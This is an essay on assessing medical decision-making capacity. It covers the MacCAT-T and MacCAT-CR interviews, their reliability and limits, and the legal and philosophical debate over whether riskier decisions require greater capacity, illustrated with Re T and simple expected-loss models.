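Researchers enrolling people in clinical trials use a related interview, the MacCAT-CR. Morena, Lippi and colleagues (2024), in *Capacity to Consent in Healthcare*, describe its 21 items, which cover the same four abilities. Understanding is scored from 0 to 26, because a volunteer has to follow the study's purpose and procedures as well as its risks and benefits. Appreciation is scored from 0 to 6, and the other two scales are the same as in the MacCAT-T.

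The MacCAT-CR has no official pass mark either, but a research team can set one for its own trial. CATIE, a large American trial of antipsychotic drugs, required volunteers to score at least 16 on understanding, according to *Most schizophrenia patients able to consent*, a report in the trade press. In a separate group of 106 people, most of whom had schizophrenia or a related disorder, Scott and his co-authors recorded an average of 18.4 for those who consented, 19.8 for the five who refused, and 6.0 for the six whom assessors judged incapable. Five people are too few to support much of a conclusion, but their scores give no reason to treat refusal as a sign of poor understanding.

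A cutoff score almost anywhere between 6 and 18 would have excluded most of the six, along with some of those who consented, whose scores varied a good deal. A research team can accept excluding people who consented because a volunteer it turns away normally loses only a place in a trial, but a patient whose doctors find that she lacks capacity may lose control over her own treatment.

### Agreement between assessors

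An interview is of little use if competent interviewers reach different verdicts with it. At the Maudsley Hospital in London, two interviewers saw the same 55 newly admitted psychiatric patients, up to a week apart. Each used the MacCAT-T along with an ordinary clinical interview, then judged whether the patient had capacity to decide about treatment. They agreed on 91% of the patients. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.82. The kappa between the interviewers and the patients' own clinical teams, who judged capacity without the MacCAT-T, was only 0.51.

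Three psychiatrists and a psychologist also judged the patients from written transcripts. Their agreement with the interviewer averaged 0.60 when they had only the transcripts, and well over 0.80 on a second set with a short summary of each patient's history. They had more practice by then, which may explain some of the improvement.

The interview gave these experts the same evidence, but it did not specify where to set the threshold for capacity. When they met to discuss the cases that had divided them, they found that they differed mainly over how much inconsistency to tolerate. Some thought that even a brief moment of insight showed that a patient could appreciate her situation, while others thought that any significant wavering showed she couldn't. They also suspected that they had been more willing to find capacity in patients who agreed to treatment.

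Bilanakis and colleagues report even closer agreement among three psychiatrists who scored 39 patients in Greece, with figures between 0.96 and 1 on a similar scale. But only one psychiatrist interviewed each patient, while the other two listened to the recording. This shows that clinicians can score the same answers alike, which is easier than getting the same answers from a patient on two different days.

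Clinicians seem to agree much less when they have no structured interview. Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, asked five specialists, among them a psychiatrist, a geriatrician and an anaesthetist, to interview 34 outpatients with schizophrenia however they liked. Their ratings of the four abilities varied greatly. But each specialist discussed a medical scenario from their own field, and since capacity is decision-relative, a patient might really have been better at deciding about an anaesthetic than about a psychiatric drug. The London results are better evidence that a structured interview improves agreement, because everyone there was judging a decision about the patient's psychiatric treatment.

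### How common is incapacity?

The two London interviewers found that 44% and 45% of their patients lacked capacity. Bilanakis and colleagues cite other studies in which about 60% of psychiatric inpatients lacked it. These rates are well above the 26% for medical inpatients in the meta-analysis that Fogal and Schwan cite. Still, a large minority of psychiatric inpatients, and in some hospitals a majority, can decide for themselves.

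The share of depressed patients found to lack capacity depends heavily on how doctors assess them. Hindmarch and colleagues describe one group of 67 depressed inpatients in which clinicians using the MacCAT-T found that 31% lacked capacity. In another group, doctors relying on their own judgment found that only one patient in 35 lacked it. The patients may have differed in how ill they were, but a tenfold difference suggests that unaided doctors miss many cases.

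Diagnosis is a weak guide to capacity. Morena and colleagues pooled six studies that compared 189 people with bipolar disorder to 324 with schizophrenia or related conditions. The bipolar patients did slightly better on appreciation, but the researchers found no significant difference on the other three abilities. Among patients in remission, the difference in appreciation was not significant either.

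The timing of an assessment also matters. *The MacCAT-T* (1997) describes the interview's first trial, in which researchers interviewed 40 patients recently admitted with schizophrenia and 40 matched people without mental illness. The patients did worse on understanding and reasoning, although many did as well as the healthy group. For appreciation, 78% of the patients got full marks, compared with only 38% in the Greek study. Bilanakis and colleagues suspect the gap arose because they saw their patients within three days of admission, while the American patients had been in hospital for four days on average and had had more treatment. The Greek patients also had a wider range of diagnoses, so the comparison is rough, but it supports Appelbaum's advice to assess a patient twice.

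### No gold standard

Close agreement between assessors doesn't show that they are right. Researchers can check a new blood test by comparing it with a better one or waiting to see who falls ill, but nobody has an independent measure of capacity to compare with the MacCAT-T.

Reviewers who examined 23 capacity instruments in 2006 found that researchers had usually validated them against doctors' opinions. This is a problem because the instruments exist largely to correct those opinions. When an interview and a doctor disagree about a patient, the interview may be too strict or the doctor may have missed something. The reviewers also found that the instruments used the same terms differently. In some, "reasoning" meant giving rational reasons, while in others it meant making a reasonable choice, a test that critics had rejected decades earlier. Six instruments covered only understanding. The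 reviewers concluded that the two MacArthur interviews had the most supporting evidence.

Use of the MacCAT-T has grown faster than the evidence for it. Mather, Ece and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging*, found that it was the most common measure of its kind in research on middle-aged and older adults between 2018 and 2023. But across all the measures, over 90% of the articles they reviewed reported nothing about reliability or validity.

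The lack of a gold standard is a weaker objection than it looks, because capacity is partly a judgment about how much ability is enough, and no measurement could settle that completely. Researchers can still check whether the scores vary as expected, and to some extent they do. Patients with more disorganised thinking score lower, and healthy people seldom score very low. These findings justify using the interview as evidence, but not letting its scores decide a case.

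### Memory for words

A patient who has to explain her treatment aloud needs memory and verbal skill as well as understanding. In the MacArthur study, psychiatric patients of lower socioeconomic status were worse at paraphrasing what they had heard. Among the 1,447 volunteers in *Decision-making capacity for research participation among individuals in the CATIE schizophrenia trial*, those with better verbal memory and faster mental processing had higher scores for understanding, appreciation and reasoning. Some low scorers may understand what matters for their choice but forget the details, a possibility that researchers on surgical consent have since explored.

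In the MacArthur study, patients with schizophrenia scored an average of 4.7 out of 10 for understanding when they had to explain all five paragraphs at once. Their average rose to 6.2 when they heard the paragraphs again one at a time, and to 6.9 when they only had to recognise the right information. A clinician who judged these patients on their first attempt would therefore have underrated many of them. But 31% of the patients with schizophrenia still scored 5 or less on the recognition test, against 5% of the depressed patients and 2% of the heart patients. A poor memory for words can't easily explain those scores. The MacCAT-T reduces the risk of underrating patients, because the clinician goes through the information topic by topic and can explain it again.

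### Emotion and values

The other main complaint is that the interview measures thinking and neglects feeling. Depression is the usual example, because a depressed person may understand everything she is told and still decide in a way she wouldn't if she were well. Hindmarch and colleagues describe John Smith, a man with severe depression and a treatable lung disease, who refused treatment and died before anyone had tried to treat the depression.

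Grisso and Appelbaum can reply that appreciation already covers some of this. By their definition, a patient may lack appreciation because of "cognitive deficits or emotional states", and the bus driver lost her two points for that reason. Several of the philosophers and doctors in Hindmarch and colleagues' review also see the trouble as a failure of appreciation. Halpern, for instance, describes patients who can still go through the steps of weighing the options, but whose despair makes them so certain of one future that no evidence can change their minds.

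Elliott's objection is harder to meet. He argues that a depressed person may know that a drug trial could harm her and not care. She appreciates the risk, so she would score full marks, but he doubts that the decision is really hers or that anyone could hold her accountable for it. The women with anorexia who did well on the MacCAT-T raise the same problem.

Clinicians could add a fifth test, for whether a patient cares enough about her own welfare. That might catch some of these cases, but it could also disqualify people who have good reasons to stop caring about survival, like the dialysis patient in the first section. It is probably safer to treat a high score as inconclusive when a patient has an illness known to alter what people want. The clinician would then have to ask how long she has held these values and whether she held them when she was well.

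### Time, ready-made questions and language models

Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025), in *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR*, cite a survey in which only 4% of psychiatrists used the interview in their clinical practice. They estimate that it takes 20 to 25 minutes, which is not long for a decision about major surgery. They think a greater obstacle than time is that clinicians have to write new questions for each treatment.

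They tried to remove this obstacle for lecanemab and donanemab, two antibody drugs that modestly slow early Alzheimer's disease. These drugs are a good test of the method because they can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, and the people who might take them have memory problems. Up to 20% of people with mild cognitive impairment lack capacity, but doctors often assume these patients have capacity because their diagnosis is mild. In contrast, doctors and relatives tend to underestimate the capacity of people with Alzheimer's.

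Karneboge and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts vote, see how the others voted, and vote again. Twenty-five clinicians took part in the first round and 21 in the second. For each drug, they chose three features, two benefits, and two risks that a patient should be able to explain. At least 80% of the clinicians agreed on each item in the final list. A patient considering lecanemab should know, for example, that she would have an infusion at a clinic every two weeks and three to five brain scans in the first year. She should also know that the drug slows the loss of everyday functioning by 37%, and that 3% of patients have symptoms from brain swelling or bleeding.

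A shared list saves time and makes assessments easier to compare, but this one shows how much an assessment depends on which facts are listed. In the first round, 12% of the experts chose severe bleeding in the brain as one of lecanemab's two most important risks, and in the second round nobody did. Nobody in either round chose donanemab's small added risk of death. Doctors are still supposed to explain these dangers, but a patient could get full marks for understanding without showing that she knew about them. One expert also complained that patients need to hear what the 37% means. A patient could repeat the number correctly without knowing whether she would notice the difference.

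Clinicians might eventually ask language models to draft such questions or score the answers. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, 18 physicians and 17 psychologists to decide whether people with neurodevelopmental disorders should be eligible for support. Among both the models and the clinicians, ratings of how well a patient functioned were not significantly related to the decision about support. The models rated themselves as more intellectually humble than the clinicians rated themselves, but the models' humility was unrelated to how consistently they decided. The study did not test capacity assessment, but capacity assessors also have to turn ratings of a person's abilities into a yes or no. A model might therefore score every MacCAT-T answer correctly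 and still base its verdict on something else, as the clinicians in this study apparently did.

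## Re T and the claim that graver decisions need greater capacity

Grisso and Appelbaum thought the ability a patient needs to make a decision depends partly on its possible consequences for her. An English judge had said much the same in 1992 in Re T, a case about a young woman who refused a blood transfusion. His remark became one of the best-known statements of the sliding scale, although the outcome of the case did not depend on it.

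### A refused transfusion

Miss T was about 20 and 34 weeks pregnant when she was in a car accident. Three days later she was admitted to hospital with pneumonia and severe chest pain, and the staff gave her oxygen and repeated doses of pethidine, a narcotic painkiller. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness. Miss T had never joined the faith, but after some time alone with her mother, she suddenly told a nurse that she did not want a blood transfusion.

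That night she went into labour, and her mother rode with her in the ambulance to the maternity unit. There she refused blood again. She asked a doctor whether he could use something else, such as sugar solutions. He said there were other fluids, though they carried oxygen less well, and that women seldom needed a transfusion after a caesarean. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had read to her or explained. The baby was stillborn. Miss T developed an abscess in her lung and went onto a ventilator. The anaesthetist in charge would have given her blood at once if she had not refused it.

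T's father and boyfriend went to court. Mr Justice Ward heard the maternity doctor's evidence by telephone late at night. The doctor said T had been drowsy and not fully rational, and Ward allowed a transfusion. By the full hearing, less than two days later, the doctor had changed his account, and Ward decided that T had had capacity after all. He still allowed further transfusions. Nobody had warned her that she might die without blood, so he concluded that her refusal did not cover the emergency.

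In *Re T* (Court of Appeal, 1992), three judges upheld the result for different reasons. Lord Donaldson thought the evidence would have justified finding that T lacked capacity, and also that her mother had overborne her will. Butler-Sloss left Ward's finding of capacity alone and relied on the mother's influence.

Donaldson also wrote guidance for doctors. He explained that pain, shock, tiredness or drugs may reduce a patient's capacity without removing it, and that doctors should then ask whether she had a capacity "commensurate with the gravity of the decision". He added, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." He did not say how much greater, or how a doctor would measure it.

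The guidance fits awkwardly with what Donaldson said elsewhere in his judgment, where he insisted that an adult with capacity may refuse treatment for irrational reasons or for none. A patient who gives no reasons gives her doctors very little evidence of ability, yet they are supposed to require a lot of it if her life is at stake. He also told doctors to resolve any doubt in favour of preserving life.

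### What later courts made of it

Five years later the same court repeated the principle in *Re MB* (Court of Appeal, 1997). Miss MB needed a caesarean because her baby was lying feet first, and her doctors put the risk to the baby at 50%. She wanted the operation and signed the consent form more than once, but she had a phobia of needles. When the doctors offered to put her to sleep with a mask instead, she panicked at the sight of it. The judges wrote that graver consequences call for a "commensurately greater" level of competence. But they also found that her panic left her unable to make any decision, so she lacked capacity by any standard and the sliding scale again made no difference.

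In a 1993 consultation paper, the Law Commission, then working on the reforms that led to the Mental Capacity Act, cited Donaldson's idea with approval. In a second paper later that year, it admitted to "some difficulty" with the idea. It reasoned that some decisions require a patient to understand more information than others, but that understanding in broad terms is always enough.

The Act does not mention a sliding scale, and Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin (2023), in *Risk and Capacity*, argue that it does not contain one. They cite a 2021 High Court ruling that judges do not examine capacity to consent and capacity to refuse separately, but ask only whether the person can make a decision about the treatment. The Supreme Court took a similar approach later that year. It also referred to a passage in the Act's official code of practice which says that understanding is "even more important"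 when a decision could have grave consequences. A defender of the sliding scale could draw some support from that passage, although it may only mean that assessors should take more care.

In *Arskaya v Ukraine* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Ukraine because doctors had accepted a patient's refusals of life-saving treatment at face value, although he showed symptoms of a mental disorder. Shipsides and colleagues take this to mean that assessors must spend more time and effort when the risk is higher. This differs from Donaldson's demand for greater capacity, since a more thorough assessment may not require more ability from the patient.

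### The first sliding scales

American writers had developed the idea before Donaldson. In 1982 a presidential commission on medical ethics suggested that a patient needs less capacity when the consequences of the decision are minor. The ethicist James Drane turned this into a three-tier scheme in articles published in 1984 and 1985.

Drane's lowest tier covers treatments that are safe and clearly in the patient's interest. For these, she only has to be aware of her situation and go along with the treatment. The middle tier covers decisions where the diagnosis is doubtful or the treatment carries real risks. Here she must understand the options and choose on that basis. The top tier covers choices that look both dangerous and unreasonable, such as refusing a simple cure for a fatal illness. For these, she must appreciate what she is doing and explain it in terms of her own beliefs and values.

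So a patient on a higher tier has to show different abilities as well as more ability. The MacArthur results later cast doubt on whether such tiers form a simple hierarchy.

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who had both worked on the presidential commission's report, gave the sliding scale its fullest early defence in *Deciding for Others*, a 1986 article that they later expanded into a book. They argue that capacity is assessed to settle who has the final say, and that this should depend on both the patient's self-determination and her well-being. If her choice can do her little harm, there is little reason to override it, even if her abilities are weak. If it would probably kill her, respecting a badly made decision could do her far greater harm, so she should have to show more ability. The standard therefore depends partly on the expected harm or benefit of the choice she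 has actually made. Buchanan and Brock thought that people already judge each other's competence this way in everyday life. Grisso and Appelbaum later adopted a version of the view, comparing capacity to a balance with a movable fulcrum.

Suppose a feverish man has appendicitis. He knows that his appendix is infected and the surgeon wants to take it out, but he is vague about what would happen if he waited, and he can give only thin reasons for whatever he decides. His confusion will probably do him no harm if he agrees to the operation, but he may die because of it if he refuses. He would give the same answers in a MacCAT-T interview either way, yet on Buchanan and Brock's view he could have capacity to accept the operation but not to refuse it, a consequence they recognised and accepted.

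### Able to say yes but not no

Many critics think the consequence is absurd. Culver and Gert pointed out that the man has one task, to understand the operation and decide for or against it. Wicclair, a philosopher who debated the matter with Brock in 1991, argued that a patient has to weigh the consequences of both options whichever he prefers, so it "seems odd" that one answer should take much less ability than the other. The philosopher John Harris called the idea "palpable nonsense" when responding to a case about an adolescent.

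English law does let adolescents consent to some treatments that they may not refuse, but one can defend that rule without a sliding scale. Lawlor (2015), in *Ambiguities and Asymmetries in Consent and Refusal*, discusses Neil Manson's proposal that adolescents share with other people the authority to permit treatment. If a parent or a court can also give permission, a girl's consent may be enough for treatment to go ahead while her refusal is not enough to stop it. This explanation doesn't depend on her ability to decide. It doesn't apply to the man with appendicitis, because a competent adult shares that authority with nobody.

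Lawlor (2016), in *Cake or Death?*, thinks that Harris and others have confused two claims: that the man becomes less able when he switches from yes to no, and that the amount of ability others require of him changes. The sliding scale implies only the second. The first would indeed be strange, but the second is no more contradictory than being tall enough for one fairground ride and too short for the next.

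That answers the charge of incoherence, but a practical problem remains. Suppose the doctors have assessed the man and concluded that he is able enough to accept the operation but not to refuse it. If they then ask him what he wants, they are pretending to offer a choice, because they will operate whatever he answers. Lawlor concludes that doctors could act on the asymmetry here only by deceiving the patient.

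*Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, a systematic review by Berens and Kim (2022), found that defenders of the sliding scale respond in several incompatible ways. Some concede that the asymmetry is odd but think the scale is worth keeping anyway. Brock argued that consenting and refusing are different decisions, because a patient must have reasoned differently to reach different conclusions. Others, including Govert den Hartogh, hold that a refusal may give doctors a reason to assess a patient they would not otherwise have assessed, but that if he fails the assessment, his consent is no more valid than his refusal.

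Brock's answer is the weakest of these. A refusal may well come from worse reasoning than a consent would, but then the problem is the bad reasoning, not the risk. Den Hartogh's answer seems the best, and it concedes very little. If the man with appendicitis agrees to surgery and turns out to lack capacity, a surrogate will almost certainly consent for him, and he will have the same operation.

### Whose idea of harm?

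To apply a sliding scale, an assessor has to decide how bad each outcome would be. Elyn Saks, a legal scholar, asked in 1991 who should define harm when the assessor and the patient disagree. Lord Donaldson thought that Miss T's mother, for example, would put her daughter's eternal salvation far above a longer life. To someone with her beliefs, accepting blood is the more dangerous choice. If the scale followed her values, she would need more capacity to accept blood than to refuse it, whereas most doctors would require more capacity to refuse it.

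An assessor could try to use the patient's own values, but if he doubts her capacity, he may also doubt that the values she expresses are really hers, as the judges did with Miss T. Saks later allowed that risk might matter for "extremely consequential" decisions, though she still objected to letting the assessor judge which choices are good.

Wicclair worried that assessors who favour paternalism could use their freedom to set the standard for a dangerous refusal so high that nobody could meet it. They could also set it so low for patients who agree with their doctors that anyone would pass. The second danger is easy to overlook because nobody complains when a patient agrees with the doctor.

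Supporters reply that a fixed standard would be more paternalistic. If it were high enough to stop the man with appendicitis from dying because he was confused, it would also disqualify many people from decisions that could hardly hurt them. Den Hartogh adds that doctors would have to stop presuming capacity and examine everyone. This is a fair point against a high fixed standard but has less force against a low one. With a low standard, though, doctors would have to accept some confused refusals that end in death.

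Wicclair also objected that the sliding scale makes a rule stated by doctors and judges circular. The rule is that nobody may overrule a competent patient for her own good. If "competent" means able enough, given the risks, for others to leave the decision to her, then the rule means only that nobody may overrule the patients whom nobody may overrule. Carl Elliott, another critic, thought that the sliding scale confuses two questions: whether the patient is competent, and whether others should respect her decision.

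Brock answered that the promise would be empty only if assessors could find a patient incompetent just because they thought it right to overrule her. On Brock's account, they must also identify a problem with her understanding or reasoning. He and Buchanan had considered separating Elliott's two questions but decided against it, because the whole purpose of the finding is to settle who decides.

Brock's answer saves the promise from being a tautology, but the promise is still weaker than most patients would suppose. A patient with perfect abilities can refuse anything, but one with ordinary lapses keeps that right only while the stakes are modest, and she may not find this out until she refuses something important. Culver and Gert's approach is more transparent, because they would call such a patient competent and then argue openly for overruling her. But the law forbids overruling her. In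 England and Wales, the Court of Appeal described an adult's right to refuse treatment as absolute, provided she has capacity. A doctor who thinks a refusal would be disastrous therefore has a strong incentive to find that the patient lacks capacity.

### Complicated or merely dangerous?

Some critics accept that riskier decisions often require more ability but deny that risk is the reason. They think people confuse risk with complexity. A dangerous decision tends to involve more facts and more remote consequences, so fewer people can manage it even if the standard stays the same.

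Shipsides and colleagues use this idea to explain how the Mental Capacity Act can take account of risk without a sliding scale. Under the Act, the information a person must understand includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. They imagine two people recovering from head injuries who each want to make a speculative investment, one with a small part of his savings and the other with nearly all of them. The first needs to understand only that he might end up slightly poorer. The second needs to understand what care he will need, what it will cost, and how he would pay for it if he lost the money. Even if their abilities are identical, only the first may have capacity. This also avoids the asymmetry between consent and refusal, because a patient needs the same information about both options whichever he chooses.

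But riskier decisions often aren't more complex. Brock made this point in defence of the sliding scale, and Malcolm Parker, who opposes it, agrees that a dangerous procedure may be very simple and a safe one complicated. "You will probably die without this operation" is easier to grasp than the differences between two harmless heartburn pills. Complexity therefore can't justify Donaldson's sentence as he wrote it.

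The Act also leaves assessors some room to bring risk back in. Someone has to decide which consequences are relevant, and an anxious assessor can always add more. If he does so whenever he fears the outcome, he is in effect using a sliding scale.

### The acrobat, and cake or death

If complexity doesn't explain why graver decisions should need greater capacity, supporters have to show that risk alone does. Ian Wilks tried to do this with an acrobat of "middling reliability". She would be foolhardy to walk a tightrope without a safety net, but there is nothing wrong with her walking it with one. Wilks thinks it is correct English to say that she is competent to walk the rope with the net but not without it. The rope is equally hard to walk in both cases, so the difference must lie in the risk.

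Manson made two objections. First, being competent to walk a rope is different from being competent to decide to walk it, and a foolhardy acrobat may be able to make up her own mind. Second, walking with a net and walking without one are separate tasks, while a patient faces a single decision with two possible answers.

Lawlor thinks the first objection fails because Wilks was talking only about skill on the rope and meant it as an analogy. To answer the second, he borrows an example from the comedian Eddie Izzard, who imagined a Church of England version of the Spanish Inquisition in which the inquisitors offer their victims "cake or death". This is one decision with two options, and almost anyone can make it, but a mistake in one direction would be fatal. Lawlor finds it reasonable to require more competence of a person who picks death than of one who picks cake.

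Lawlor then adds a variation that somewhat weakens his own case. A man picks death over cake because he is trying to lose weight and hasn't yet learned what the English word "death" means. He is plainly not competent to choose, and wouldn't have been if he had picked cake. Lawlor says it would still have been all right to give him the cake, because his incompetence wouldn't have mattered. But if that is why people may give him cake, they need only recognize that cake is harmless, and don't need a lower standard of competence for those who choose it.

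Lawlor uses the twist against Wilks, who had claimed that checking less carefully whether someone meets a standard is the same as lowering it, much as a teacher who sets an easier exam lowers the standard for a grade. Lawlor disagrees for a good practical reason. Before an assessment, doctors can honestly tell a patient that they will go ahead if he agrees and look more closely at his capacity if he refuses, because nobody yet knows whether he would pass. So although Lawlor defends the substantive view in principle, he bases his advice to doctors on how carefully they should check.

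Pickering, Newton-Howes and Walker (2022), in *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense*, reject the substantive view altogether. As Douglas (2022) explains in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*, they suspect that the acrobat example confuses competence with safety, since the net makes her safer but no better at walking. More importantly, they think that such examples aren't enough. Anyone who proposes to set the required ability by the level of risk must explain how the risk determines it, and they see "no logical connection" between the two. The difficulty of a decision might be relevant, but it often doesn't match the risk, since a choice between safe options can be hard and a choice between dangerous ones easy.

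Suppose, for example, that the surgeon tells the man with appendicitis that he has a 5% chance of dying without the operation, then corrects the figure to 50%. The man now has a much better reason to agree, but he needs the same abilities to think about 50% as he did to think about 5%. There is also no rule for how far the higher risk should raise the threshold of ability.

This is a serious objection, though it also counts against a fixed standard. Den Hartogh complains that people who want one have never shown where to set it or why. There is also an obvious reason why risk might matter: mistakes are worse when the stakes are higher. Douglas accepts this, but only as a reason for assessors to set a more demanding test. He leaves open whether the decision itself requires more ability.

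### Why the two sides disagree

Berens and Kim found 41 publications from 1984 to 2021 (36 articles and five books) that argued for or against the sliding scale. Twenty-two supported the substantive view, that riskier decisions require greater ability. Another 12 supported only the epistemic view, that the required ability stays the same but assessors need more evidence of it when the risk is higher. The remaining seven supported neither. The substantive view came first. Six of the eight publications from before 1990 supported it, and none supported only the epistemic view.

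A narrow majority in a list like this doesn't show who is right. Wicclair wrote three of the 12 epistemic publications, and Kim wrote one of the 22 substantive ones. The more useful finding is that a writer's position follows closely from what they think capacity is.

| What the publication takes for granted | Publications | Support the substantive view |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity depends only on a person's abilities | 9 | 0 |
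| Capacity also depends on circumstances such as risk | 17 | 16 |
| Assessors judge ability first, then separately decide who has the final say | 7 | 0 |
| Assessors settle who has the final say in a single step | 12 | 12 |

The rows don't add up to 41 because Berens and Kim counted a publication only if it made its assumption clear. They had to interpret what many writers meant, but the pattern is too strong to be a product of their interpretation.

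Part of the disagreement seems to be about what "capacity" means. If capacity is something in the patient's head, like eyesight, then danger can't change how much of it she has or needs. If having capacity means by definition that others should respect her decision, then anything that bears on whether to respect it may be relevant, including the danger. The charge that the sliding scale confuses having capacity with having the final say convinces only those who already think the two are different. It appears in five of the seven publications that separate them and in none of those that equate them.

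Even if everyone agreed on a definition, they could still disagree about whether the surgeon should let the man with appendicitis go home. The sides also disagree about what counts as harm. Of the 15 publications that relied mainly on a shared or objective idea of well-being, 12 supported the substantive view, compared with two of the six that relied on the patient's own idea of it. One would expect this if Saks was right about the difficulty, because a writer who thinks that everyone can recognise a bad outcome will be readier to let assessors raise the standard to prevent one.

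Hardly any of the critics think risk is irrelevant. Berens and Kim found no publication that attacked the epistemic view, and many who objected to requiring more ability for a risky decision accepted that assessors could require more evidence of that ability.

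## One operation, two thresholds: setting the test by the cost of mistakes

In *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, Pugh (2024) imagines Joe, who has cancer that his doctors found early. A safe, simple operation may save his life. Pugh asks whether doctors should require more of Joe if he refuses the operation than if he accepts it. Suppose Joe is a borderline case, who follows most of what the surgeon tells him but is vague about the rest. On the substantive view, he needs more ability to refuse than to accept, which critics find absurd. Pugh and Douglas both think doctors may treat the two answers differently even if both take the same ability.

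### What Joe needs and what he has to show

Douglas distinguishes two standards. The *true standard* is the level of ability that is in fact enough to make Joe's decision autonomous, meaning that he governs it by his own beliefs and values. The *test* is the level he has to show before his doctors treat the decision as autonomous. Doctors can choose the test, for example by deciding which MacCAT-T scores to accept, but they cannot choose the true standard.

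They also can't apply it directly, because they don't know exactly how able Joe is or exactly how able he needs to be. They have only his answers and behaviour to judge his ability by, and philosophers disagree about what makes a decision autonomous. Another interview might tell them more about Joe, but it won't settle that disagreement.

Any test will therefore sometimes give the wrong result. An easy test will pass more people who lack capacity, and a hard one will fail more people who have it, so Douglas asks how much harm each mistake would do. Doctors are supposed to offer only treatments they think will benefit the patient, and he assumes that their judgment is fairly reliable. If Joe lacks capacity and accepts the operation, his doctors will probably do him good by following his answer. If he lacks capacity and refuses, they may let him die of a curable cancer by following it. Douglas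 concludes that doctors have reason to set a harder test for refusals, whether or not the true standard for capacity is the same for both answers.

This argument is older than Douglas's version. Berens and Kim found seven publications, starting with Drane's in 1984, that defended the sliding scale as a way to balance the two kinds of mistake, but few of them explained how the balancing was supposed to work.

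### The arithmetic

A small model with invented numbers, used only for illustration, makes the balancing explicit. Let *p* be the chance that Joe has capacity. Let H be the harm of honouring a choice he lacked the capacity to make, and A the wrong of overriding a choice he had the capacity to make.

A counts even when the operation would be good for him, because overriding an able person can be wrong even when it benefits him. Pugh borrows an example from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, of a man who smokes although he knows it is bad for him. If others should respect his choice, the reason can't be that he is the best judge of his own interests.

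If the doctors honour Joe's choice, they make a mistake only if he lacks capacity, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × H. If they override it, they make a mistake only if he has capacity, so the expected loss is *p* × A. Honouring the choice has the lower expected loss when *p* × A > (1 − *p*) × H, which simplifies to *p* > H/(H + A).

Suppose the assessment leaves Joe's doctors 60% confident that he has capacity.

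| Case | H | A | Honour the choice if *p* exceeds | Verdict at *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe accepts | 2.5 | 10 | 0.2 | Honour |
| Joe refuses | 40 | 10 | 0.8 | Override |
| Joe refuses, and overriding him is a graver wrong | 40 | 40 | 0.5 | Honour |

In the second row, the expected cost is 0.4 × 40, or 16, for honouring the refusal and 0.6 × 10, or 6, for overriding it. Joe is equally able in every row, and the true standard never changes, but the doctors need more confidence before they act on an answer that could lead to his death. In practice they would require better answers in the interview, assuming that people who give better answers are more likely to have capacity.

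The formula does not itself set a harder test for refusal. If a surgeon offered Joe a dangerous operation with little prospect of success, honouring a muddled consent could do more harm than honouring a muddled refusal, and the harder test would then apply to consent. Douglas's conclusion about refusals holds only because doctors mostly offer treatments that help.

The formula also needs a value for *p*, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate it, because no gold standard shows how often people with a given score truly have capacity. *Neuroethics and treatment without consent* mentions cutoffs that its research group worked out for a standardised test with three choices, one of which was to do nothing, and two pieces of information for and two against each. But the group warns against simply extending the cutoffs to real decisions, which are more complex. A doctor's *p* is an informed guess,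 so the model is better for checking an argument than for deciding a case.

### The cost of overriding an able person

Pugh thinks Douglas has weighed only one of the possible mistakes. If Joe has capacity and refuses, surgeons who operate anyway violate his right to decide what happens to his body. This wrong also grows with the stakes, because momentous decisions do more than trivial ones to determine whether a person's life follows his own values. Pugh gives the example of women whom doctors wrongly judge to lack the capacity to refuse interventions in childbirth.

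The table's last row supports this objection. When A and H both rise to 40, the threshold returns to 0.5. The threshold depends only on the ratio of A to H, so if both grow at the same rate, it stays the same however dangerous the decision becomes.

Pugh shows that A rises, but not that it rises as fast as H. If A only doubled to 20, the threshold for Joe's refusal would be about 0.67, and his doctors would still need more confidence in his capacity to accept his refusal than to accept his consent. In other cases, A may exceed H. A committed Jehovah's Witness may think a forced transfusion is worse than death. If her doctors accept that valuation, the threshold falls below 0.5, and they should honour her refusal even if they think she probably lacks capacity. So the model doesn't support a general rule that riskier decisions need a harder test. Someone also has to choose the numbers, which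 raises Saks's question of who defines harm again.

Pugh also argues that Douglas gives a patient's welfare priority over his autonomy. Most medical ethicists hold that nobody may override an autonomous choice for the chooser's own good, and Pugh infers that avoiding false positives should not come first. But that principle concerns choices that doctors know to be autonomous. It doesn't show how to weigh a 60% chance of wronging Joe against a 40% chance of letting him die because he was confused.

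### Fixed and variable thresholds compared

In *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, Kim and Berens (2023) defend a threshold that varies with risk by comparing the mistakes it produces with those of a fixed threshold. They imagine a scale of ability from 0, for someone in a coma, to 100, for someone with perfect abilities. People near either end are easy to judge, so the dispute concerns a zone of uncertainty in the middle. Kim and Berens place the fixed threshold at the midpoint of this zone because it takes no account of risk. The variable threshold is lower for low-risk decisions and higher for high-risk ones.

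| | More false negatives | More false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk decisions | Fixed threshold | Variable threshold |
| High-risk decisions | Variable threshold | Fixed threshold |

Because low-risk decisions are much more common, a variable threshold overall wrongly disqualifies fewer people who have capacity than a fixed one does, but wrongly passes more people who lack it. This is one answer to the charge that sliding scales are paternalistic, since most of the people it wrongly passes face decisions that can do them little harm.

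Another invented example shows what the comparison leaves out. Suppose there are 100 borderline patients, half of whom have capacity, and that 80 face low-risk decisions and 20 face high-risk ones. For every 20 patients, the midpoint threshold produces four false negatives and four false positives. The lower threshold produces one false negative and eight false positives, and the higher threshold produces eight false negatives and one false positive.

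| Mistakes per 100 patients | Fixed threshold | Variable threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives, low risk | 16 | 4 |
| False negatives, high risk | 4 | 8 |
| False positives, low risk | 16 | 32 |
| False positives, high risk | 4 | 1 |

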